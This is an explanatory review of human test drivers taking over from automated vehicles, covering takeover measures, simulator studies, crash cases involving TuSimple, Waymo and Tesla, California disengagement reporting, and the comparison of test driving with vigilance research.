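Researchers use several measures of how well a driver controls the vehicle after a takeover, and each has a blind spot:

| Measure | What it records | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lane deviation | The vehicle's greatest distance from the lane centre, or the standard deviation of its position in the lane | A deliberate lane change looks like poor control |
| Steering reversals | How often per minute the driver turns the wheel one way and then back by more than a set angle, such as 1° | Attentive drivers make small corrections too |
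| Peak acceleration | The hardest braking or sideways acceleration | Some hazards require hard braking |
| Minimum time to collision | The smallest value of the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed | It covers only the obstacles in the calculation |
| Time until control is stable | How long steering and lane position take to settle | Researchers have to decide what counts as settled |

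For example, a car 30 metres from a stopped van and approaching it at 15 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. A driver who brakes so that this time never drops below two seconds keeps a much better margin than one who lets it fall to half a second.

*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) cites a threshold of 11 m/s² for the combined maximum of braking and sideways acceleration, above which a takeover is unsatisfactory. Hard braking alone wouldn't normally reach that figure, but braking at 8 m/s² while swerving at 8 m/s² would, because the two accelerations are at right angles and combine to give 11.3 m/s².

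*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, calls for measures that combine the vehicle's movement with the driver's experience of the takeover. The driver's opinion helps in designing a comfortable consumer car, but it can be an unreliable measure of whether the vehicle stayed in its lane.

### How long the vehicle takes to settle

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced motorists aged 28 to 67 in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself at 70 mph along a motorway with gentle curves. In the drive mentioned earlier, the automation switched off when people looked away from the road. In another, it switched off predictably, after every six minutes. Drivers then had to steer and control the speed themselves for a minute.

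After both kinds of switch, drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds. The number of corrections then rose sharply and didn't settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the switch, by which time a car at 70 mph has gone more than a kilometre. Lane position followed a similar pattern. The first ten seconds were probably calm because the car was still roughly on the path the automation had set and the driver had hardly begun to steer.

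Drivers made more corrections after the predictable switch and also kept their eyes more steadily on the road. Merat and colleagues took this as a sign of better control, so making more corrections isn't necessarily bad.

A test driver should need less than 40 seconds to avoid a van, since the people on the simulated motorway had been free to look away and nothing there forced them to act quickly. But if a second hazard appears within half a minute of a takeover, the driver may still be settling down from the first.

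### Faster vehicles, wider drift

Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) gave drivers a harder test in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, a study for the Mineta Transportation Institute in California. They recruited 40 licensed drivers through flyers around a university campus. Four dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 36 people aged 18 to 65. The participants first drove the simulator by hand. Later the car drove itself at 55 or 65 mph in the right-hand lane of a motorway, until a tone and an icon signalled that the automation had switched off. The automation switched off at the end of a straight, just before a left-hand bend, so the car would leave the lane on the right if the driver did nothing.

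After the takeover, drivers' greatest distance from the lane centre averaged 1.45 metres, compared with 0.6 metres when people drove the same kind of bend by hand. The car was 1.9 metres wide and the lane 3.6 metres, so its wheels crossed a lane marking once it was 0.85 metres off centre. The worst driver strayed 3.94 metres, more than the width of a lane. Although 69% left their lane unintentionally, all but one of the 36 drivers described the takeover as successful. A company that relies on its test drivers' accounts after a shift could miss many poor takeovers that would show up in the vehicle's data.

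Speed had a large effect. The greatest drift averaged about 3 feet (0.9 metres) at 55 mph and 6.5 feet (2 metres) at 65 mph. Some of the increase is simple geometry. If a car goes straight on for *t* seconds at speed *v* while the road bends away with radius *R*, it ends up off course by roughly

*v*²*t*² / 2*R*

With the same delay, going from 55 to 65 mph increases this distance by 40%, or by about 65% if the road starts straight and curves steadily more sharply. The observed drift more than doubled, so the higher speed with the same delay doesn't explain all of the increase.

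Slower reactions don't seem to explain the rest. The effect of speed on how soon people started steering depended on their age. At 55 mph, the youngest group took 2.21 seconds to start steering and the over-55s took 1.35. The youngest started sooner at 65 mph, where they were slightly quicker than the oldest. Presumably people also steered less accurately at 65 mph, although a sample of 36, split by age, speed and time in automation, can't establish the exact size of the effect.

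About 78% of drivers accelerated after the takeover, when they might have been expected to slow for the bend, and speeds reached almost 90 mph. Afterward, about a third of those who accelerated remembered braking. Favaro and colleagues suggest that drivers may have been compensating for the car slowing down once the automation released the accelerator, but they don't think this explains such high speeds.

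Test drivers should do better than these volunteers, who had no training in supervising automation and had less reason to fear leaving the road in a simulator. But speed is likely to affect test drivers too, because part of its effect comes from the movement of the vehicle and applies to any driver. Favaro and colleagues suggest lower speed limits for vehicles that rely on a human as backup.

### Startle and surprise

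Some of a driver's bad inputs may begin as a reaction to a shock. Pilots also have to take over from automation when something goes wrong, and aviation researchers distinguish between startle and surprise.

Startle is a physical and emotional response to something sudden, intense and apparently threatening. The reflex comes within about a tenth of a second. The eyes blink, the shoulders rise, the elbows bend and the fingers curl. If the threat continues, the heart beats faster and stress hormones follow. Surprise is a response to an unexpected event, and it interrupts what a person is doing while they try to make sense of the event. A display that quietly goes black can surprise a pilot without startling them. Lightning can still startle a pilot in a forecast storm, when it isn't much of a surprise.

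In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested 26 professional pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew eight short flights. In one, an engine failed. In another, heavy cargo broke loose with a loud scraping noise and the nose pitched up violently. Around the time of each event, pilots heard a number every two and a half seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each flight, they rated how startled and surprised they had been.

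Pilots who reported more startle answered the number task more slowly, but surprise had no significant association with how quickly they answered. The task measures pilots' spare mental capacity, so it doesn't show whether they flew worse. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, with some finding that startle has little effect on performance or even improves it.

A silent failure on the road often surprises drivers without startling them much, because an obstacle such as a stopped van just gets closer. A vehicle that suddenly swerves or brakes hard can both surprise and startle them. Surprise may also be more harmful to a driver than it was to these pilots, since a pilot in the air usually has longer to work out what has happened than a driver three seconds from an obstacle.

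This could spoil a takeover in several ways. A driver who is still trying to understand the event may freeze, as some people on the Swedish test track seemed to do when they never put their hands on the wheel. A driver under acute stress may fixate on the most obvious threat and turn the wheel harder than necessary, or may press the wrong pedal, which may be what happened to the Mineta drivers who accelerated but remembered braking. Neither driving study measured startle, so these links are plausible but unproven. A *narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise* recommends training pilots with varied, unexpected events because practice may weaken the fear that strengthens a startle response.

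### How a correction becomes an overcorrection

Drivers overcorrect when they steer too much, notice the result late and then steer too much the other way. It happens more easily at speed because the same turn of the wheel has a much larger effect. If the tyres don't slip, a car's sideways acceleration is approximately

*a* = *v*²*δ* / *L*

where *δ* is the angle of the front wheels in radians and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. Take a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, whose driver turns the steering wheel by 15 degrees and so turns the front wheels by about 1 degree. At 25 mph the sideways acceleration is 0.8 m/s², a gentle movement. At 65 mph it is 5.3 m/s², an emergency swerve. Tyres do slip a little, which reduces the second figure, but the driver still gets several times as much acceleration from the same movement of the hands.

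The vehicle's response also comes late. Even if a swerve produced 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration immediately, the car would have moved only 9 centimetres sideways after a quarter of a second. An anxious driver might think they hadn't steered enough and steer more. After a full second at the same acceleration, the car would have moved 1.5 metres and be travelling sideways at 3 metres per second.

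Straightening the wheel doesn't stop this sideways movement, because the car is now pointing across the lane. The driver has to steer the other way. If the swerve lasts *T* seconds and an equally strong counter-turn follows at once, the car moves sideways by a total of

*a* × *T*²

A one-second swerve at 3 m/s² moves the car 3 metres sideways if the driver immediately counter-steers just as hard for another second. If the driver straightens the wheel but waits half a second before counter-steering, the total is 4.5 metres, enough to put the car in the next lane. A frightened driver may then counter-steer harder than they first steered and send the car towards the other side of the road. Because the driver is reacting to where the car was a moment ago, the swings can grow until the tyres lose their grip or a tall vehicle rolls over.

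### A truck that veered at 65 mph

On 6 April 2022, a test driver and a test engineer tried to switch on the automation in a truck that the developer TuSimple was testing on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. Just afterward, the truck veered left, crossed a lane and the shoulder at 65 mph, and hit the concrete barrier.

According to the company's statement to NHTSA, reproduced in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), a computer that the crew hadn't initialised turned the truck's steering to the left. The driver took over the steering and brought the truck back, but only after its front left tyre and side panel had touched the barrier. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was a scuffed tyre and a broken radar unit. However, a pickup in a neighbouring lane could easily have been in the way.

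According to the blog post, the driver reacted about as quickly as anyone could realistically hope. The formula for a swerve and counter-turn also applies when a machine makes the first turn, with *T* as the driver's delay. Suppose a faulty command pushes a truck sideways at 2 m/s² and the driver counter-steers equally hard. The truck moves 2 metres in total if the delay is one second, and 6 metres if it is 1.75 seconds, which would be respectable in most takeover-time experiments. A good driver may therefore be unable to contain a steering fault at motorway speed. The fault in Tucson also came just as the crew was switching the automation on, when a driver expects to be giving up control.

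TuSimple blamed the incident on human error. But the steering command was two and a half minutes old, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) cites Carnegie Mellon University researchers who thought common safeguards would have prevented the crash. They argued that a driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working, and that the system should never allow such a sharp turn at 65 mph. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the company later accepted that its computer system shared the responsibility, and that federal truck regulators closed their investigation without a penalty.

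People familiar with the company told the *Wall Street Journal* that test drivers had also complained that turning the wheel didn't always switch the automation off, and that managers had dismissed the complaints. It isn't clear whether this affected the Tucson driver, but if it did, the truck caused part of the delay.

### A takeover that hit a motorcyclist

On 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes in Mountain View, California. A car to its left began to move into its lane to get around a box truck. The test driver took control and steered right. A motorcyclist doing about 28 mph had just entered the right-hand lane to overtake, and the minivan's rear corner hit the motorcycle. The rider went to hospital with injuries. This is Waymo's account in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018).

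This driver would have scored well on most measures of a takeover, because he noticed the car, reacted quickly and avoided it. But he didn't know about the motorcycle behind him, and a time-to-collision calculation that covered only the car on the left would not have accounted for it either.

Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) acknowledges that people sometimes have to make split-second decisions without enough context. The company simulated what its system would have done and concluded that the system would have avoided a collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane. Waymo had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a simulation has to assume how other road users would have behaved. Still, this modest response wouldn't have required the minivan to enter a lane that the driver hadn't checked.

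If the simulation is right, the takeover was a false alarm in the signal detection sense, and it led to a motorcyclist's injury. The usual advice to take over when in doubt remains sensible, but taking over is safer when the driver brakes within the lane, as the Oxfordshire bus drivers usually did. Braking can also be risky if someone is following closely.

Crash reports to NHTSA show a similar pattern. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction from July 2021 to June 2025. The test vehicle struck the other vehicle in 8 of the 24 crashes where a test driver had deliberately switched the automation off beforehand, compared with 1 of the 30 where a test driver was aboard and the automation was still on. Drivers tend to take over when a situation is already dangerous,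 so the difference doesn't prove that their steering was to blame, and Espeland draws no conclusions about safety from the figures.

### When the vehicle injures its driver

Sudden manoeuvres by the automation can also injure the test driver who is supposed to correct them. In 2026 the news site TechCrunch obtained US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records of workplace injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The records listed at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash, sprains and back pain, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. One Waymo vehicle braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work.

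Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes at least two cases in which the vehicle braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers said their vehicles braked for debris that didn't exist and stopped abruptly when an internal problem shut down the whole automated system. Some told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

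Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven. Waymo also pointed to its mileage. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the rising count alone doesn't show that the vehicles became rougher. But the records show that test drivers face sudden, forceful events that can startle them. A driver whose head has just been thrown forward may have only a second or two to decide whether to release the brakes to avoid being hit from behind.

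### Where the hands should be

Keeping their hands on the wheel made little difference to whether drivers crashed on the Swedish test track, where they struggled to realise that the car wouldn't act. It helps more with a steering fault, because a driver touching the wheel can feel it start to turn before the vehicle has moved much, and can resist straight away.

Resting the hands on the wheel has drawbacks too. Favaro and colleagues found that people who rested their hands there for comfort made small unintended steering movements, which the researchers had to exclude when timing real responses. In a prototype that hands over control when the driver turns the wheel, such movements might accidentally switch off the automation. The wheel can also injure a hand. When one Waymo test driver's vehicle unexpectedly reversed, the fast-moving wheel caught his hand and bent it until he heard a crack,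 according to the TechCrunch investigation.

Hands in the lap avoid both problems but take longer to reach the wheel. If this adds 0.3 seconds to a one-second response, the truck in the earlier example moves 3.4 metres sideways instead of 2. Hovering, with the hands close to the wheel but not gripping it, looks like a reasonable compromise, though it must be tiring over a two-hour stint. Little direct evidence compares hovering with keeping the hands in the lap, and the best position may depend on the likely fault. If a vehicle tends to fail to detect obstacles at low speed, keeping a foot over the brake probably helps more than either hand position.

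## What do road-testing records show about test drivers?

The only large public collection of professional test drivers' reaction times comes from California, which for a few years made companies report how long their drivers took to resume control. In the first reports, drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took a little over 0.8 seconds on average after the vehicle alerted them, much faster than the averages in most simulator experiments. But the California times cover only takeovers that followed an alert, and the reports omit hazards that nobody noticed. Evidence on whether test drivers prevent crashes comes mainly from a Waymo study of its own fleet.

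### Under a second, at two companies

Since 2014, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements each year. Bosch, Delphi, Google, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla and Volkswagen filed the first reports on 1 January 2016, covering September 2014 to November 2015. Early reports had to include how long the driver took to assume manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (Dinges and Durisek, 2019).

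Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed those first reports. They used reaction times from only Google and Mercedes-Benz, because they considered the other companies' figures too vague:

| Takeovers | Number | Mean (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, system failures | 165 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Mercedes-Benz, system failures | 487 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Both, bad weather | 10 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
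| Both, other road users | 11 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Both, construction zones | 5 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Both, system failures on streets | 639 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both, system failures on highways | 13 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract mentions differences by cause and road type, but none of these differences in the means was statistically significant. The smaller groups had only 5 to 13 takeovers, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

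At 40 mph, a vehicle travels 15 metres in 0.83 seconds. The average again does not reflect the slowest responses. One Mercedes-Benz takeover lasted 7.95 seconds, long enough for a vehicle to travel 142 metres at the same speed.

Mercedes-Benz reported a disengagement about every 1.7 miles, and Google reported one about every 1,200 miles. Google's drivers took over more often than that, because the company didn't have to report routine takeovers. They still handled far fewer failures than Mercedes-Benz's drivers, but responded to alerts just as quickly. This fits the simulator finding that a loud tone can bring back a driver's attention after it has drifted, though it doesn't show that Google's drivers would have been equally quick without the tone.

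*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* extended the analysis to November 2016, covering 12 companies, 144 vehicles and about 1.1 million automated miles. The test drivers' average reaction time was 0.85 seconds. The data include the first year's reports, so the agreement with the earlier analysis is only partly independent evidence.

Both teams compared the result with an earlier experiment in which people driving test vehicles took 0.82 seconds to brake, and about 0.27 seconds longer in their own cars. Dinges and Durisek similarly compared the 2015–2017 reports with published brake reaction times for cars and motorcycles. But a brake reaction time normally includes the time taken to notice the hazard, whereas the California times were measured only from when the system had detected a failure and alerted the driver. Similar times therefore don't show that supervising drivers react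 to hazards as fast as ordinary motorists.

### What stops the clock

The DMV defined reaction time as the time from the alert to the moment the driver "assumed manual control", but companies interpreted that moment differently. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) found that companies had no standard way to measure reaction time and hadn't adequately described the methods they used.

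Delphi's drivers kept one hand on the steering wheel and the other on a switch that cut power to the automation. Pressing a switch under the fingers takes much less time than moving a foot to the brake. Bosch said it couldn't time every disengagement because a driver can resume control without an immediate, measurable movement of the wheel or pedals. A driver whose vehicle is already going straight at a suitable speed may not need to do anything right away.

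Most of the earlier simulator experiments recorded a takeover only after a definite amount of steering or braking, so their times may include a step that the road records leave out. This difference in measurement could explain some of the professionals' apparent advantage. Some of the advantage is probably real, since many of the people in simulators were busy with another task. No one can separate the two effects using these records.

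The records also don't include how long the driver had been watching when the alert came. A company could have found out whether its drivers reacted more slowly in the second hour of a stint, but outsiders can't tell from the public data.

### Missing times, zeros and a four-hour reaction

Many of the recorded takeover times aren't exact. Delphi recorded its measured takeovers as "less than 1 second", and Nissan used the same entry for almost every failure of its automation. Suppose a company has exact times for 60 takeovers, averaging 0.7 seconds, and enters another 40 as "less than 1 second". The true average could be from 0.42 to 0.82 seconds. Banerjee and colleagues counted such entries at their upper limit, which would give 0.82. This is cautious, but it makes the average depend partly on how a company filled in the form.

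Nissan also recorded a reaction time of zero whenever the driver took over without an alert. These zeros lower the average even though no driver reacts faster. For example, if drivers respond to 60 alerts in 0.8 seconds on average and a company records another 40 takeovers as zero, the average falls to 0.48 seconds.

Volkswagen's figures cause a bigger problem. Lv and colleagues report that its takeovers took 3.06 seconds on average and 21 seconds at most, with three entries of 29, 737 and 14,284 seconds (nearly four hours) excluded. Banerjee and colleagues suspected that the longest was a measurement error, which seems likely, though they couldn't confirm it. If all 261 of Volkswagen's disengagements had a recorded time, including the three entries would raise its average to about a minute.

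Even without those entries, Volkswagen's drivers appear to have taken more than three times as long as Google's to respond. Perhaps Volkswagen's alerts were less urgent, or the company timed drivers until they did something more definite. Dixit and colleagues left Volkswagen out. They wrote that every firm except Google and Mercedes-Benz had given only upper limits, which doesn't match Lv and colleagues' account. Adding 258 Volkswagen takeovers at 3.06 seconds to the Google and Mercedes-Benz system failures would raise the overall mean from 0.84 to about 1.5 seconds. The 0.83-second figure is therefore a fair summary of two companies' records but a poor estimate for test drivers in general.

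### Did drivers slow down as the miles added up?

Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers' reaction times rose as a company accumulated automated miles. The correlation was 0.12 at Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 at Google, both statistically significant. Banerjee and colleagues found similar correlations (0.11 and 0.19) in data covering a longer period. Both teams thought drivers came to trust the technology more, or became less alert, as it improved.

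This is what we would expect from Koopman and Osyk's argument about better prototypes, but even the largest of these correlations accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reaction times. The miles are also totalled across the company, so a driver hired last week is credited with all of the fleet's experience. A drift this small could come from new drivers, different routes, less urgent alerts or a change in how the company logged its times.

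Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi also analysed takeover times from the California tests of 2014 to 2017, looking for effects of trust and experience. They apparently found no clear effect, since the correlations they report for Waymo (−0.07) and Mercedes-Benz (0.30) were not significant. With only 23 and 15 data points, they could have missed an effect of the size the other teams found. The records therefore don't show whether professionals take over more slowly as a prototype improves.

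In months when the automation switched itself off more often per mile, drivers also took over more often on their own initiative (a correlation of 0.73). Dixit and colleagues concluded that failures made drivers trust the automation less. But difficult roads and immature software would increase both kinds of disengagement even if drivers' trust stayed the same. The data also came from two companies with very different failure rates, which could produce a strong correlation by itself.

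### Takeovers with no starting time, and hazards with no record

When a driver takes over without an alert, it is unclear when to start measuring their reaction time. It could be when the hazard became visible, when an attentive person would have realised that the automation wasn't handling it, or when this driver realised it. The system's log records none of these moments. A researcher could estimate the first two from video, but the companies didn't have to supply any.

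The takeovers that matter most for judging a test driver are those in which the driver has to notice a failure that the car has not signalled. Google reported 69 of these among its 341 disengagements in the first reporting period, counting only those it considered necessary for safety. It replayed each one in a simulator and found that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not acted. It judged the other 56 safety-critical too, for example because the car had misread a traffic light or failed to yield properly to a pedestrian. The reported data do not show how much time the driver had left in any of the 69 cases.

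Google's test drivers prevented 13 collisions in about 424,000 miles, which is evidence that professional drivers notice dangerous mistakes. Their success rate also depends on how many they missed. Google's cars had nine reported crashes in the same period, and Dixit and colleagues considered none of them the automated car's fault. If the drivers caught everything they could have caught, their record was 13 out of 13. A driver who misses one such hazard in five would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 13, so the sample is too small to show that Google's drivers were reliable.

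Soon afterwards, in February 2016, a test driver did not take over when a Google car wrongly expected another vehicle to give way. The car scraped along the other vehicle's side while still in automated mode. Because the driver hadn't taken over, there was no disengagement or reaction time to record. If the other vehicle had braked, there would have been no collision to report either, and the mistake might have gone unrecorded outside the company.

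By the same logic, the Tempe driver's last trip would have added only one unremarkable takeover time to a record of this kind.

A vehicle can still crash after a test driver takes over. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype in Mountain View that decided to yield to a pedestrian but didn't stop, so the test driver took control as a precaution. A car ahead was also yielding and another vehicle was changing lanes behind, so the driver could do little except brake, and the vehicle behind hit the prototype. Dixit and colleagues list 12 crashes up to February 2016, and in three of them a test driver had switched the automation off moments before the crash.

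### What California collects now

Permit holders covered more than nine million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Their reports recorded when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The reports excluded tests in other states and on private roads, as well as commercial operations under a deployment permit, and the DMV warned against using them to compare companies.

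California has since abandoned this kind of reporting. In April 2026, the California DMV announced new rules, some of which take effect in stages (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies will instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, mileage and crashes. The announced measures don't include takeover time.

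The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports gave it no meaningful insight into safety. The old figures mixed malfunctions with drivers' cautious or routine decisions, and companies counted disengagements inconsistently. Bosch and the developer Cruise, for instance, had classified all of theirs as planned tests. Under the new rule, a takeover counts only if the driver is responding to a malfunction or deterioration that stops the system from driving reliably.

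This is a sensible way to measure the automation, but it will probably reveal less about test drivers. A driver who takes over because the vehicle is getting uncomfortably close to a cyclist may no longer generate a report, even though the job requires that judgement. The same regulations require test drivers to monitor the vehicle's steering and braking, the road, and the automation's decisions.

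The hard-braking reports could help a little. They cover events on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more in which the vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph). These criteria would include some abrupt takeovers but exclude a dangerous swerve without braking. Researchers would also need to know whether the person or the automation had braked to learn anything about drivers from these events.

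### Collisions that Waymo's drivers prevented

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, later applied the replay method to a much larger fleet. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove in the Phoenix suburbs in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. It also covers 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. The company counted every contact with another road user or object, however slight.

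For each disengagement, Waymo's engineers simulated what the vehicle would have done over the next few seconds if the driver had not taken over. They ran the software version the vehicle had used that day and gave it the recorded sensor data and the vehicle's position and motion before the takeover. If the simulated vehicle overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they replaced that path with a prediction of how the person would have reacted. The prediction came from a model of human braking and swerving that Waymo had fitted to real collisions and near-collisions. If the two still touched, the engineers counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity.

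| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped vehicle | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

One of the actual contacts happened in driverless operation. Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, but Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated versions because the simulation predicted a somewhat worse impact without the takeover. By this count, the operators prevented 27 contacts and made two milder. Including those two, 19 contacts occurred with operators aboard. There would have been 46 without the operators, so they prevented a little under 60%.

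Thirteen of the 19 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo, usually while it was stopped or slowing down. An attentive operator could have done little about most of those, so the 40% figure is not a failure rate. Operators were much more effective when another vehicle turned across their path or drifted into their lane, because they could see those hazards develop. In four cases, a driver tried to pass on the right as the Waymo prepared to turn right. The operator took over each time, and in simulations without the takeover, the Waymo turned and the two vehicles collided. Those operators evidently knew what was beside or behind them, unlike the Waymo driver who steered into a motorcyclist in 2018.

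Some of the prevented contacts would have been fairly serious. Five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag in either vehicle deployed or would have been expected to, were simulated. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 events to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

These counts depend on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. In the one simulated head-on collision, a car going the wrong way late at night hit the Waymo at 29 mph after the Waymo had braked to a complete stop. The engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had swerved, there would have been no contact. The model also gave a single response to each situation, although real people vary widely in how soon they brake. Schwall and colleagues accept that a different model could change the results. But Waymo had little incentive to exaggerate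 the number of prevented contacts, since each one counts against its automation.

Over the year, operators prevented about one contact per 226,000 miles. An operator who drives 100 miles a shift and works 230 shifts a year would therefore prevent about one every ten years. Events this rare are far less frequent than the signals in any laboratory test of vigilance, yet the operators caught at least 27. Their readiness to take over may have helped. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation, which implies over 27,000 disengagements in the year, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. Drivers who take over that often stay in practice and act on weaker evidence than someone who waits to be certain.

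The study can't show what share of hazards operators missed. Waymo simulated what would have happened after each takeover, but when an operator overlooked a hazard that then resolved itself, there was no takeover to simulate. The study also doesn't report reaction times or how far into their shifts operators took over.

### Tesla and the supervised robotaxis

Newer evidence comes from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. These cover robotaxis, including some that carry passengers with an employee aboard to supervise. Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars and a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). An observer on the passenger side has no steering wheel or pedals and can't do a test driver's job, so a crash with one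 aboard is little evidence of how well someone at the controls would have coped.

Some Tesla crashes involve a remote operator, who sees the road through cameras and a data link, rather than a test driver. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four more crash reports by July 2026, one of which was officially classified as a remote-operator collision. Other crashes involve no supervisor in the car, so they don't belong in any assessment of test drivers. These include the eight crashes that Tesla's fully autonomous Cybercab had within two months of its launch, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

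It can be hard to tell which kind of crash a report describes. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Dallas in September 2026, in which a car with two riders aboard drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph. One rider later said they had sought medical care. It is unclear from the summary whether anyone was supervising the car, let alone where that person was looking.

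*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that the company's robotaxi crashes have recently risen faster than its mileage. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the supervisors got worse. The automation may have failed more often, the fleet may have moved to busier streets, or Tesla may have removed the supervisors from some cars.

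To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need the miles driven with a supervisor at the controls, the interventions that prevented a crash, and video of the seconds before each crash. Waymo published the first two for one year in one city. Without comparable data, Tesla's crash reports can't show whether its supervisors are attentive.

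## Do laboratory and simulator findings hold for real test driving?

Road-test records omit most of the hazards that test drivers overlook, so researchers have to study missed hazards mainly in laboratories and simulators. Their experiments are a fairly good guide to what makes a supervisor slow or inattentive, but a poor guide to how many seconds a test driver will take to respond or what share of a prototype's failures the driver will miss.

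### How closely test driving resembles a vigilance task

Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, took the most cited work on vigilance from each decade since the 1940s and listed the features of the tasks it described. They arrived at 18. Four are the basic parts of any such task (a person, signals, non-signals and a job to do), and the other 14 describe those parts. Cabrall and colleagues didn't rate test driving, but it is easy to compare with the 14 descriptions, some of which the table combines:

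| Classic vigilance task | Test driving |
|---|---|
| It lasts a long time | Yes, often for hours |
| Signals are rare | Yes, and usually much rarer than in a laboratory |
| Signals come at unpredictable times and places | Mostly, though drivers learn some trouble spots |
| Harmless events are frequent and look like signals | Yes, because the vehicle approaches many obstacles and brakes normally |
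| The person compares events with a memory | Often, as when judging whether the vehicle is braking late |
| The person has to respond | Yes, by taking over |
| The task is monotonous | More so on an empty motorway than in a city |
| The person works alone | Only if the company uses one-person crews |
| The person gets no feedback | Partly, because a harmless miss may go unnoticed |
| Signals are faint and brief, but clear to someone who is alert | Often not, because a stopped van is large and stays in view |

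Laboratory observers also usually look for one kind of signal, whereas a prototype can fail in many ways. The biggest difference may be the consequences of a miss, which none of the 18 features covers. An observer who overlooks a double jump of Mackworth's pointer does no harm, but a test driver who overlooks a pedestrian may let someone die. That should encourage test drivers to concentrate, though wartime radar observers still missed signals when the stakes were high.

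Cabrall and colleagues then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against their list. In 39 tasks, people responded to the road or the car's movement by driving, for example by steering back to the lane centre. The other 30 involved something artificial, such as pressing a button after a tone. On average, the driving tasks had 36% of the classic features, compared with 64% for the artificial ones. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that the well-known vigilance decrement has little in common with experiments on driving.

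The difference is smaller than it looks, because many publications described their tasks poorly. The raters couldn't tell whether a feature was present in 46% of cases for the driving tasks, compared with 13% for the artificial ones. Of the features they could judge, about two-thirds were present in the driving tasks and three-quarters in the artificial ones. The review is therefore weak evidence that driving differs from a vigilance task.

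Few of these tasks explicitly involved automation, and automation makes driving more like a classic vigilance task. Cabrall and colleagues found that Gold and colleagues' takeover experiment had half of the 18 features of such tasks. They estimated that takeovers could share about 83% of the features if the driver was alone, had little to do for long periods and had to judge when imperfect automation was wrong. Many test drivers work in similar conditions.

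### Do experiments exaggerate the problem or understate it?

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory. If so, people doing varied work that matters to them might stay attentive longer than laboratory volunteers.

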